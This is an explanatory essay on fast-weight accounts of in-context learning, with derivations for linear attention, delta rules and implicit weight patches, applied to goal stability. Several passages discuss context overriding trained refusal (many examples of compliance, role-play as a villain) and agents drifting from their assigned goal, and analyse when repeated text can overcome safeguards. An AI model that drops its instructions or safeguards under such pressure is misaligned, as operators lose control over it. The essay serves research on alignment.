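# In-Context Learning as Fast-Weight Plasticity, and What It Implies for Goal Stability

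## What are fast weights, and what would it mean for a goal to be stable?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs probabilities for what comes next. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights, or parameters, which determine how strongly each unit in the network affects the units it feeds. Training adjusts the weights over an enormous body of text. The developer then freezes them, so every user of that version of the model gets the same weights. When text goes in, each unit computes a value, called an activation, from the values that reach it. Activations matter only while the model is working on that text.

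A frozen model can still take up a new task from its prompt, the text it receives at the time of use. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) gave Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model with 494 million weights, a single word or number in a bare input-and-output format, without saying what to do with it. Depending on the test, the right answer was the word's opposite, its past tense, its French translation, a country's capital, or the result of a small sum. The model scored between 0 and 3 percent, usually because it copied the input. With sixteen solved examples placed before the input, it averaged 89 percent, and no weight had changed. Nothing in the bare format showed which task the model faced, so the low score does not mean that it lacked the French words or the capitals. Much of what the examples did was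 show it which task to do.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gave the name in-context learning to a change in a model's behaviour that comes from examples or information in its prompt, while its weights stay the same. GPT-3, the model in the paper, had 175 billion weights, and its prompt could hold roughly 10 to 100 examples. It answered 64.3 percent of a set of trivia questions correctly with no examples, 68.0 percent with one and 71.2 percent with several. The paper left open whether a model learns a task afresh from the examples or recognises one from its training.

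In small networks, at least, context can either select among behaviours stored in the weights or supply the information for new ones. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained a two-layer network on sequences from a fixed number of random processes, in which each state depended only on the one before. When there were few processes, the network learned to identify which one had produced a sequence and to retrieve the statistics it had stored for that process. When there were many, it estimated the statistics from the sequence itself, and could then predict sequences from processes that were not in its training data. This matters for goals because, if context mostly selects among behaviours already in the weights, the behaviours a prompt can bring out depend on what training put there.

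### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a small feed-forward network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

The attention layer moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value (Irie and Gershman, 2025, *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*). The query represents the information to search for, the key is what queries are compared with, and the value is what the token contributes to the output. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, which gives one score per token. The softmax function turns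 these scores into positive shares that add up to one, with the highest scores getting much the largest shares. The output is the average of the values, weighted by those shares. The MLP processes each token's vector separately, so attention is the only part of a block that moves information between tokens.

For this to work, the model has to keep the keys and values of the tokens it has already read. This store grows with every token, in every layer, and starts empty in each new conversation. Sixteen examples in a prompt affect the answer to a seventeenth question through this store. Most engineers would call it a record of past activations. We can also describe it as a set of connections, because without the softmax step the stored keys and values combine exactly into a single matrix, which acts on each new query as a layer of weights would.

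### Where fast weights came from

The idea of temporary connections in a neural network is several decades older than the transformer. It draws on Hebbian learning, the rule that a connection between two units grows stronger when both are active together. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) gave every connection a slow weight, which changed gradually and held long-term knowledge, and a fast weight, which changed quickly and decayed towards zero. The connection's effective strength was the sum of the two. They described the fast weights as a "temporary overlay" on what the network knew.

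Hinton and Plaut's 1987 experiment closely resembles the worry about language models. They trained a small network on 100 random pairs of patterns until its slow weights held all the knowledge. The network then learned five unrelated pairs, which disrupted some of the old ones. When they retrained it on some of the original hundred, the pairs they left out at first improved almost as much as the pairs they rehearsed, even when they rehearsed only ten. The fast weights had cancelled the changes that the later learning had made to the slow weights. Once the fast weights decayed, the newer associations came back, so the brief retraining had restored old behaviour without erasing the later training.

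In that network, however, fast and slow weights both learned by gradient descent, which nudges each weight in the direction that reduces error. They differed only in learning speed and decay. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* (1992) describes a design closer to present-day models, in which one network learns to produce weight changes for a second network, depending on the input. Training therefore shapes the rule by which a new input rewrites the temporary connections. In a transformer, the matrices that produce keys, values and queries play the role of the first network.

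Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, made the link with attention explicit. They added to a recurrent network, one that reads a sequence step by step, a matrix of fast weights $A$ and updated it at each step by

$$A(t) = \lambda A(t-1) + \eta\, h(t)h(t)^{\top},$$

where $h(t)$ is the network's current vector of activations, $\lambda$ sets how fast old traces fade and $\eta$ how strongly the new one registers. Starting from an empty matrix, they showed that applying $A$ to the current state gives the same result as comparing that state with every earlier one and adding up the earlier states in proportion to their similarity, with older states discounted. The fast weights never had to exist as a separate matrix in the computer.

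In practice, fast weights improved memory. Ba and colleagues tested whether a network could read a string of letter-digit pairs and then recall the digit paired with a given letter. With 20 recurrent units, the fast-weight network got 1.8 percent of the strings wrong, while an LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time, got about 61 percent wrong. With 100 units, neither made any errors. The work was also partly motivated by biology, since synapses change on timescales between those of brief neural activity and lasting memory.

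In a language model, the slow weights are the parameters learned during training, which stay fixed during use. The fast weights are temporary connection strengths that the model computes from its current input and uses as short-term memory.

### What post-training puts into the slow weights

Pre-training on large amounts of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then use post-training to turn it into a model that answers questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, describes the usual sequence. Developers train the model on examples of instructions being followed well, train a second model to score answers by human preference, and then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. Some developers also train for personality. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, Anthropic first added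 a stage of "character training" with its Claude 3 models.

The result is a set of trained dispositions, such as refusing harmful requests or speaking as a helpful assistant. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models to refuse, using three methods on each. All nine combinations reduced compliance with harmful requests, some only modestly and some nearly to zero. Most also made the models refuse many harmless requests.

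What post-training leaves unchanged matters at least as much here. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the internals of base models with those of their post-trained versions. Both stored facts, such as which country a city is in, in almost the same places, and the activation pattern that separates true statements from false ones was very similar. The pattern that separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers was different. Post-training had added new internal representations of the facts, but the base model's representations still worked when the researchers inserted them into the post-trained model. If dangerous knowledge behaves the same way, a model that refuses to share it still contains it.

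Something similar holds for the assistant persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 characters, from editor to ghost, and recorded the activations. The main direction along which the characters differed was how much they resembled the default assistant, and a very similar direction already existed in the base models the researchers examined. More generally, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training elicits and refines one of them. The others remain available. Anthropic's summary of *The Assistant Axis* describes the models as "only loosely tethered" to the assistant role.

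### Three ways a goal can fail to hold

Goal stability is the degree to which a model, as its context changes, keeps pursuing the aims it got from training or instructions. "Goal" is used loosely here to include dispositions such as refusal, and does not imply that the model wants anything. Stability is not good in itself, because a model could hold just as firmly to a bad aim. People who say that a model has lost its goal may mean any of three things.

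Context may override a trained disposition. A model that would refuse a request sent by itself may comply after many examples of an assistant complying, or after the user has drawn it into playing a villain. The slow weights have not changed, so the model refuses again in a new conversation.

Later context may also override an earlier instruction. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, define goal drift as an agent's departure over time from the goal its instructions specified, where an agent is a model that acts over many steps. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told agents built on models from 2024 and 2025 to run a simulated fund for maximum profit, then sent them messages urging them to cut emissions. All the models except the oldest, GPT-4o-mini, kept pursuing profit for 30 steps with only small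 fluctuations. But several of them continued the drift when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. The instruction and the pressure against it are both in the context. On a fast-weight reading, both are temporary, and the slow weights can contribute only a trained habit of giving the instruction precedence.

Finally, the slow weights may change through further training or direct editing. Skianis and Likas had stronger models write the effect of the sixteen examples into the small model's weights. One of them, Claude Fable 5.1, typically changed about 8,500 of the small model's 494 million weights, and in the runs it completed, the edited model scored 88.5 percent with no examples in the prompt. Such a change outlasts the conversation, but it can work for fewer wordings of the task than the prompt it replaces. When Skianis and Likas reworded the test as a question and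 answer, the edited model's accuracy fell to 13 percent, while the unedited model with examples in its prompt reached 89 percent.

Scores on the original wording did not distinguish the edited model from the prompted one. Telling a lasting change from a temporary one requires removing the context and checking whether the change remains. The remedy also depends on this distinction, because clearing the conversation does not reverse a change to the slow weights.

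### What the fast-weight account has to add

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, states the sceptic's case: "Every conditional model changes its output when the input changes." The jump from near zero to 89 percent fits that description without any mention of weights. So does the return of the old behaviour when the examples are removed, because the input is back to what it was. *Learning without training* (Dherin et al., 2025) writes the effect of a context as an implicit change to the model's weights, but even an exact translation could still be only a second name for the same fact, and a description that fits whatever the model does can't be used to predict when a safeguard will fail.

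To be useful, the account would have to predict how many examples it takes to overcome a disposition of a given strength. It would also have to predict whether later text weakens the effect of earlier text or adds to it, and whether a long session weakens an instruction the way new entries crowd out old ones in a small memory. Can we predict any of these things by treating the context as a temporary change of weights, or only that the model responds to its prompt?

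## How is attention a learned rule for changing connections?

A few lines of algebra show why attention without softmax is equivalent to a matrix of changing connections. The fast-weight account is literally true only in this case, and this case makes the account specific enough to be proved wrong. The matrix has a fixed size and a definite rule for changing, and both affect how much influence an early instruction keeps as more text follows.

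### From a list of keys and values to a matrix

Let $x_t$ be the vector that represents token number $t$ as it enters an attention layer. Its key, value and query come from three matrices of slow weights:

$$k_t = W_K x_t,\qquad v_t = W_V x_t,\qquad q_t = W_Q x_t.$$

The match between the current query and an earlier key is their dot product, $k_j \cdot q_t$, a single number that is larger the more closely the two vectors point the same way. Softmax would turn these numbers into shares. If we leave it out and weight each value by the raw match, the output is

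$$y_t=\sum_{j\le t} v_j\,(k_j\cdot q_t).$$

Writing the dot product as a row times a column, $k_j^{\top} q_t$, lets us move the brackets:

$$y_t=\sum_{j\le t} v_j\,(k_j^{\top} q_t)=\Big(\sum_{j\le t} v_j k_j^{\top}\Big)\, q_t = W_t\, q_t.$$

The query no longer has to meet every stored key. It passes through one matrix, $W_t$, as it would through any layer of weights. Each term $v_j k_j^{\top}$ is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the $a$-th number in the value times the $b$-th number in the key. A new token adds one more such term:

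$$W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}.$$

This is a rule for changing connections. The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the strength of the connection from input $b$ to output $a$, and it rises when the key is active at $b$ and the value is active at $a$. Irie and Gershman call the rule "Hebbian-like" because it has the same form as Hebb's. Attention produces the key and the value with separate maps, so the model can store one vector under a different one, whereas the 2016 network of Ba and colleagues used the same vector of activations for both.

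Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that linear transformers are formally equivalent, up to a normalising step, to Schmidhuber's design from the early 1990s. Linear attention originally passed keys and queries through a function $\phi$ that makes their entries positive, then divided the output by a running total so that the shares still added up to one. The algebra is the same with $\phi(k)$ in place of $k$, and later models work without the division. From here on, "key" means $\phi(k)$.

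Engineers use both forms. Irie and Gershman describe the usual training method, which cuts a text into chunks, handles the tokens within a chunk as a list, and carries all earlier chunks forward as a matrix. The list suits parallel hardware, while the matrix keeps the amount of computation for each new token constant.

The matrix has the same number of entries after a million tokens as after ten, while the list keeps growing. Since the two forms give identical outputs, a model without softmax can get no more out of its list than out of a matrix of fixed size. This limit on the model's memory is hard to see from the list alone, so the matrix is more than bookkeeping for the list.

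### What training learns

The designer chooses the form of the update, which here is adding an outer product. Training then sets $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_Q$, which determine what each token writes and what later tokens look up. In this sense, the plasticity rule is learned. When the model is in use, the rule stays fixed while $W_t$ changes.

Stacking layers lets the rule depend on context. Above the first layer, $x_t$ already carries information from earlier tokens, so the same sentence can get one key at its first appearance and another at its tenth. The learned maps can even make the additive rule carry out a step of gradient descent on examples in the prompt, though whether language models do this is a separate question.

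Training therefore determines how much an instruction's key overlaps with the keys of later text, which matters for goal stability. Post-training could in principle teach a model to give system instructions keys unlike most of those in ordinary conversation, or values large enough to outweigh the conversation's, but the algebra doesn't guarantee that it will.

### How much the matrix can hold

Suppose the query is identical to one of the stored keys, $k_i$, and all keys have length 1. The matrix returns

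$$W k_i = v_i + \sum_{j\ne i} v_j\,(k_j\cdot k_i).$$

The first term is the right answer. The sum is interference from everything else in the memory, and in general it vanishes only if every other key is orthogonal to $k_i$. At most $d$ vectors in a $d$-dimensional space can be orthogonal to one another, so Schlag and colleagues put the capacity of linear attention at about $d$ associations per matrix.

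They tested this by giving small models a sequence of 20 to 600 random key-value pairs, with each key appearing once, and then asking for the value of one key. With 64-dimensional keys, plain linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs. Versions whose $\phi$ expanded the keys to 128, 256 and 384 dimensions began to fail as the number of pairs approached those sizes. Softmax attention did best, but it also had trouble converging with more than 500 keys.

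Interference is present from the start and grows with every write, so recall worsens gradually as the matrix approaches its limit. For random keys, *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) puts the noise-to-signal ratio at roughly $N/d$, where $N$ is the number of stored pairs. Every token writes to each matrix, so a hundred-word instruction makes more than a hundred writes to each. An ordinary conversation makes far more than $d$ writes to each matrix, although a model has many such matrices, several to a layer.

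How much this matters depends on what the model has to retrieve. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) shows that capacity rises from about $d$ to $d^2$, up to logarithmic factors, if the read-out only has to pick the right item from a fixed list rather than reproduce a value exactly. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) also finds that capacity depends sharply on the definition of retrieval. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) gives an exact threshold for large $d$. The best possible matrix holds $p$ associations, where $p \log p = d^2/2$. Applied loosely to $d = 64$, this formula gives about 350 associations, more than five times the limit in the experiment.

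The larger figure doesn't show that a simple choice, such as whether to refuse, is safe from crowding. The $d^2$ result assumes that every key has its own value, and the 2024 paper notes that without this assumption capacity can be as low as $d$. Refusal doesn't fit the assumption, because many different requests call for the same response.

Capacity may also matter less for ordinary text than for lookup tests. Schlag and colleagues found that the additive versions of their language models did not improve with more key dimensions, and suggest that predicting the next word may seldom require exact retrieval. A better rule for writing to memory did help, even when the models had spare capacity.

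### Correcting and forgetting

The additive rule doesn't account for what the matrix already holds, which causes errors that a larger matrix would not fix. In an example from Irie and Gershman, a model stores a value $v$ under a key and later receives the same pair again. The matrix then returns $2v$ instead of $v$. If the second value differs from the first, the matrix returns the sum of the two.

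Schlag and colleagues replaced this with the delta rule, an error-correcting method that Widrow and Hoff introduced in 1960:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}.$$

The model subtracts the value the matrix currently returns for the new key from the new value, then writes a fraction $\beta_t$ of the difference to the matrix. With $\beta_t = 1$ and a key of length 1, the new value replaces the old one exactly. Repeating the same pair then changes nothing, because the difference is zero. The model computes the step size $\beta_t$ from the current token using a separate set of slow weights, so training also teaches it how much to write for each token.

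Schlag and colleagues tested the rules on sequences of 40 key-value pairs with only 20 possible keys, so many keys received a new value partway through. Each rule had to return a key's latest value. The additive rule failed, and the delta rule did better than every alternative. The memory was large enough for all 20 keys, so the additive rule failed because the task required replacing values.

The gap was smaller on running text until the text became long. Schlag and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better, on Wikipedia articles. With a context of 384 words, models with 90 million weights scored 33.0 with the additive rule, 31.5 with the delta rule and 29.6 with softmax. They then carried the fast weights over from one stretch of text to the next without a reset. The additive model's perplexity rose above 260, while the delta model scored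 29.4. Transformer-XL, which keeps the keys and values of recent text, scored 65.5 with the same amount of memory and needed about eight times as much to reach 30.1. A purely additive memory therefore seems a poor model of any system that stays coherent over a long session.

The same contrast follows from what each rule optimises. Irie and Gershman show that each of these updates is one gradient step on its own objective. The delta rule reduces the squared error between the value the matrix returns and the value it should return, so repetition stops having an effect once that error reaches zero. The additive rule increases the agreement between the two values, which has no maximum, so repetition can always increase it further.

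The other way to make room is to forget, by shrinking the whole matrix by a decay factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 before each write. RetNet uses a constant factor. Mamba2, a widely used alternative to attention, computes the factor from each token, so it can keep its memory through one passage and clear it at another. This token-dependent control is called gating.

Decay and correction affect an old instruction differently. Schlag and colleagues consider a memory that stores two associations under keys at right angles, and update the second. A gated rule that blends old and new in the proportions $1-\beta$ and $\beta$ changes the second value as intended, but also shrinks the first to $1-\beta$ of its size. The delta rule makes the same change without affecting the first. However, Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear Attention Architectures* that the delta rule can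 correct single associations but has no general way to clear out stale ones.

Recent designs combine the two. The table gives the rules in Irie and Gershman's form, and the last column adds what each rule implies for an instruction near the start of the text.

| Rule | Update | Effect of later text on an early instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | $W + v k^{\top}$ | Text with similar keys adds to it or cancels it, without limit |
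| RetNet | $\lambda W + v k^{\top}$ | It also fades at a fixed rate, whatever the text |
| Mamba2 | $\lambda_t W + v k^{\top}$ | It fades at a rate that depends on each token |
| DeltaNet | $W + \beta_t (v - Wk) k^{\top}$ | Text with similar keys partly overwrites it; other text leaves it alone |
| Gated DeltaNet | $\lambda_t W + \beta_t (v - \lambda_t Wk) k^{\top}$ | Overwriting and fading both act on it |

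Newer versions give finer control. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Kimi Delta Attention, which extends Gated DeltaNet with a separate decay rate for each dimension of the key, so that a model can keep some kinds of content while it drops others. One number still sets both how much old content it erases and how much new content it writes. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) gave erasing and writing separate gates. At 1.3 billion weights, its model had the best overall results among several current designs, including Kimi Delta Attention and Mamba-3. A model with rules like these could learn to protect an instruction or to discard it early, and the equations alone do not determine which.

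Test-time training layers take the idea furthest. In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024), the memory is itself a small model, either a linear map or a two-layer network, and every update is a gradient step on an error that the layer computes from the text. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) showed that a broad class of these layers reduces to a learned form of linear attention. They also found several kinds of behaviour that contradict the description of such layers as memorising pairs of keys and values. The whole fast-weight account therefore needs experimental tests, because an update rule may have the form of a memory without the trained model using it as one.

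### What softmax changes

Most of the language models that people worry about use softmax attention, for which the equivalence is not exact. A softmax layer stores each key and value separately and never edits them. It also applies an exponential to the match between query and key, so no single fixed matrix gives the right output for every query.

Some versions of linear attention approximate the exponential with random features, and the approximation becomes exact only with infinitely many of them. In that sense softmax attention is also a fast-weight memory, but one with unlimited key dimensions. It is not limited to $d$ associations, but its store grows with the text. Irie and Gershman conclude that the growing list is worth keeping because of the sharpness of softmax, since without it the list is no more powerful than the matrix. They also report that transformers still beat fast-weight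 models by a wide margin at precise retrieval.

Softmax also changes how conflicting stored values combine. The shares add up to one, so the output is a weighted average of the stored values and can't grow beyond the largest of them. Every new token takes some share from the others, even if it is irrelevant to the query.

Literal fast-weight matrices are still widely used, because many recent models combine layers that have them with softmax layers. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), the Qwen3.5 models use three Gated DeltaNet layers for every softmax layer, so the largest has 15 softmax layers out of 60. Kimi (2026) describes Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights and a million-token context, as built on Kimi Delta Attention. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, counts 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers out of 93 in K3,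 and the same 69 in K3.1 Pro, which followed in November 2026.

Experimenters can test what each kind of memory does in a hybrid by removing one and keeping the other. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. They used Qwen3.5-4B, which combines softmax attention with Gated DeltaNet layers, and Falcon-H1-3B, which combines it with Mamba layers. They had each model read a context, kept either the stored keys and values or the fixed-size state, and then asked a question.

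The models kept 64 to 98 percent of their accuracy at looking up an item in the context when they had only the keys and values, but could not do it at all with only the fixed-size state. Instructions about how to answer depended mostly on the fixed-size state. After the instruction "Answer only in French", the fixed-size state alone preserved 70 to 80 percent of the models' ability to answer in the requested language, while the keys and values alone preserved about 1 percent. The fixed-size state also preserved a described persona three to five times better than the keys and values did. In one case, a model with only its keys and values could correctly name French as the language it was supposed to use, but it kept answering in English.

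Removing half of a model's memory puts it in a state that never occurred in training, which could explain some of the failures. So Afendulev and colleagues also combined the keys and values from one context with the fixed-size state from another, which kept both halves intact. In at least 99 percent of cases, the answer's facts came from the first context and its language came from the second.

Models with only the fixed-size state also made the mistakes that interference would produce. After a list of words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", they tended to misclassify "sleep" as a word from the list. After a list with "sunflower" and "moonlight", they misclassified "sunlight" in the same way.

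In these two models, then, an instruction influences behaviour through the fixed-size state, which can fade or be overwritten as later text arrives, while the keys and values preserve the instruction's exact wording. A hybrid could in principle still quote its instructions after it had stopped following them. This is only a possibility, because Afendulev and colleagues used small synthetic tasks and did not look for drift over a long session. This split between the two kinds of memory also does not apply to pure softmax models, which have no fixed-size state and must follow instructions through keys and values alone.

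### A worked example

A small example with invented numbers shows how far the rules diverge. One attention head has two-dimensional keys and values that are single numbers. An instruction to write formally stores $+1$ under the key $(1, 0)$. The later text is all informal and repeatedly stores $-1$ under the key $(0.6, 0.8)$. Both keys have length 1, and their dot product, 0.6, measures their similarity. To choose a tone, the model uses the query $(1, 0)$. A positive result favours the instruction, and a negative one favours the later text.

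Under the additive rule, the matrix starts as $(1, 0)$ and becomes $(0.4, -0.8)$ after one informal passage, so the query returns 0.4. After two, it is $(-0.2, -1.6)$ and the query returns $-0.2$, which means the passages have outweighed the instruction. After $n$ passages, the query returns $1 - 0.6n$.

Under the delta rule with a step of 1, the matrix at first returns 0.6 for the new key, where the text calls for $-1$. The difference is $-1.6$, and the update gives

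$$(1, 0) - 1.6\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.04, -1.28).$$

The query now returns 0.04, so one write has removed nearly all of the instruction's effect. But the new key returns exactly $-1$, so there is no error left to correct and further copies change nothing.

Softmax needs one more quantity, the sharpness $s$, which multiplies the matches before the exponential. In a real layer it reflects how long the query and key vectors are, so training largely determines it. The instruction gets weight $e^{s}$ and each of the $n$ copies gets $e^{0.6s}$, so the result is

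$$\frac{e^{s} - n\,e^{0.6s}}{e^{s} + n\,e^{0.6s}}.$$

This turns negative once $n$ exceeds $e^{0.4s}$, which takes 2 copies at $s = 1$ and 55 at $s = 10$.

| Copies of the later text | Additive | Delta, step 1 | Softmax, $s=1$ | Softmax, $s=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.04 | −0.15 | 0.93 |
| 10 | −5 | 0.04 | −0.74 | 0.69 |
| 55 | −32 | 0.04 | −0.95 | −0.004 |
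| 100 | −59 | 0.04 | −0.97 | −0.29 |

A real model has many heads and layers and computes a new key for every copy, so these numbers will not apply to it. But the result might still depend in the same way on the amount of text, its similarity to the instruction and the strength of what it opposes.

When later text is repeated, each copy has the same effect under the additive rule, so enough copies override any instruction whose key overlaps with that text at all. Under softmax, the copies' total attention relative to the instruction's grows in proportion to their number. A sharp head's output can therefore show little change after ten copies and still follow the repeated text by the hundredth. Under the delta rule, further copies soon have almost no effect. A smaller step only spreads the change over more copies. With a step of 0.5, the result falls to 0.52, 0.28 and 0.16 after the first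 three copies and approaches the same 0.04. In the version that Irie and Gershman describe, the step can lie anywhere between 0 and 2, and every step in that range eventually leads to 0.04.

The rules also differ in how they respond to a reminder. Suppose the user restates the instruction once after 55 informal passages. The delta rule restores the result to exactly 1, the additive rule moves it from $-32$ to $-31$, and softmax at $s = 10$ moves it from just below zero to 0.33. Position plays no part in the example, so under the additive rule and softmax the reminder would have had the same effect at the start, whereas under the delta rule its effect depends on coming last.

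Whether later text reverses the instruction depends on the similarity of the two keys, $c$, which was 0.6 above. Reversal takes more than $1/c$ copies under the additive rule and more than $e^{(1-c)s}$ under softmax. At $c = 0.1$, the additive rule needs 11 copies, and softmax needs more than 8,000 at $s = 10$. At $c = 0.9$, softmax needs only three. The delta rule settles at $1 - c - c^2$, which is positive only when $c$ is below about 0.62, so the instruction narrowly survives in the example. Once the delta rule has settled, further copies make no difference.

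Text unrelated to the instruction ($c = 0$) does not affect the result under the additive rule or the delta rule. Softmax gives it a small share of the attention, which dilutes the instruction slightly. Decay weakens the instruction whatever the text is about. At a factor of 0.99 per token, less than 1 percent of the instruction remains after 500 tokens. Decay or dilution is therefore the likelier explanation if an agent drifts during long stretches of neutral work, while interference is likelier if it drifts only when the text conflicts with its instructions.

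So far, both the instruction and the text that opposes it have been in the context. A trained disposition comes from the slow weights, and the simplest way to represent it is as a constant $b$ added to the result, with no instruction in the memory. Under the additive rule, $n$ copies of the opposing text contribute $-0.6n$, which eventually overcomes any $b$. The contribution can't go below $-0.6$ under the delta rule or $-1$ under softmax, so a disposition strong enough to outweigh that limit would survive any number of copies. The additive rule therefore implies that enough text can overcome any safeguard, with stronger safeguards requiring more text, whereas the other two rules allow for safeguards that repetition alone can't overcome.

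## Can the effect of a prompt be written as a change in the model's weights?

In a softmax layer, the context still acts through a sum of outer products, but *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) shows that the coefficient on each product changes with the query. Therefore, no single fixed matrix can replace the stored keys and values.

In *Learning without training*, Dherin and colleagues study the MLP that follows attention. They prove that, for any one token, a block gives the same output without the context as with it if the MLP's first weight matrix is changed by a certain amount. This change is the implicit weight patch. The proof makes no assumption about how attention works, so it covers softmax attention. The main objection to the proof is that it also covers much more than that.

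### The patch and its proof

Since the MLP processes each token separately, the context can reach it only through the vector that attention produces for the current token. Call this vector $a_C$ when the context is present and $a$ when it is absent. Their difference is the context vector:

$$\delta = a_C - a.$$

A researcher gets $\delta$ by running the attention layer twice, with the context and without it, and taking the difference between the outputs. The model does not compute $\delta$ in ordinary use. The context can be any part of the prompt, such as a system instruction, and $a$ then comes from a run on the rest of the prompt.

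The MLP starts by multiplying its input by a weight matrix $W$. With the context present, the result is $Wa_C$. Without it, the input is $a$, so the patched matrix has to turn $a$ into $Wa_C$. The patch that does this is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}},$$

where $\lVert a\rVert$ is the length of $a$ and must not be zero. The proof takes three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
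(W+\Delta W)\,a &= Wa + W\delta\,\frac{a^{\top}a}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}\\
&= Wa + W\delta\\
&= W(a+\delta) = Wa_C.
\end{aligned}$$

The rest of the MLP then receives exactly the numbers it would have received with the context, so its output is the same.

The patch has rank one, so it is a single outer product, like one write to a fast-weight memory with $a$ as the key. Since $W\delta = Wa_C - Wa$, the patch stores under $a$ the difference between the required value, $Wa_C$, and the current value, $Wa$. When $a$ has length 1, this is a delta-rule update with a step of 1, applied to the slow weights instead of a temporary matrix. However, the update is only a mathematical description of the prompt's effect, and the model's stored weights don't change, whereas a DeltaNet layer does change a stored matrix.

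Many other matrices would do the same job, because we can add to $\Delta W$ any matrix $N$ that turns $a$ into zero. Of all these, $\Delta W$ is the smallest in Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Every row of $\Delta W$ is a multiple of $a$, and every row of $N$ is at right angles to $a$, so Pythagoras's theorem gives

$$\lVert \Delta W + N\rVert^2 = \lVert \Delta W\rVert^2 + \lVert N\rVert^2,$$

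and adding $N$ can only make the patch larger. "Smallest" has a restricted meaning here. It covers changes that give the nonlinear part of the MLP the same input as the context would. A nonlinear function can return the same output for different inputs, so a still smaller change might sometimes work, but Dherin and colleagues set these cases aside because finding them all is intractable.

The norm of the patch is $\lVert W\delta\rVert / \lVert a\rVert$, so a patch may be large because the context changed the attention output a lot, or only because the output had a small norm to begin with. Anyone who uses the size of the patch to measure a prompt's influence has to separate these two causes.

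### A case in two dimensions

Let $W$ be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. Suppose that a token's attention output is $(1,0)$ without the context and $(1,1)$ with it. The context vector is $(0,1)$, and $a$ has length 1, so

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W+\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

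The patched matrix turns $(1,0)$ into $(1,1)$, as it should.

A second token has the attention output $(0,1)$ without the context. The patch maps this vector to $(0,0)$, so the patched matrix returns $(0,1)$, just as the original did. The patch also has no effect on any token whose attention output is perpendicular to $a$. When the attention output is partly aligned with $a$, the patch adds part of the shift. For $(0.6, 0.8)$, it adds 0.6 of the shift, and the result is $(0.6, 1.4)$.

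The context may well affect the second token too. If it moves $(0,1)$ to $(0,2)$, that token needs a different patch, with the single 1 in the bottom right corner instead of the bottom left. One prompt therefore corresponds to a different patch for every token that follows it. This is very different from linear attention, where the matrix $W_t$ is the same whatever query comes next. Dherin and colleagues show that, for a linear attention layer, one factor of the patch is the familiar sum of outer products $v_jk_j^{\top}$, and only the other factor depends on the query. With softmax, the patch no longer splits this way.

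### From one block to a working model

A real block also has a skip connection, which adds the attention output directly to the MLP's output. The context affects the block's output through this path too, and changing $W$ cannot reproduce that effect. Dherin and colleagues therefore add a second patch to the bias, a constant vector that the MLP adds to its output. This patch equals $\delta$, so part of the translation into weights consists of measuring the context's effect and adding it back.

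With both patches in place, the first block outputs the same vector as it would with the context, so the second block gets the right input, and the same argument applies to each later block. The experiment to check this used a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, where the prompt lists inputs and outputs of a linear function and the model predicts the output for a new input. Over 100 test tasks, the blocks' outputs with the context and with the patches agreed to about $10^{-6}$. The theorem already guarantees equality, so the experiment tested whether rounding errors would build up over ten layers.

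Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to every token position and to the standard block design, which normalises vectors before attention and before the MLP. They confirmed it on a five-layer transformer, again on linear regression. Within a block, they found that some tokens' patches pointed in similar directions and others did not, and this pattern was much the same from block to block. When they compared the last token's patches across blocks, they found no such pattern.

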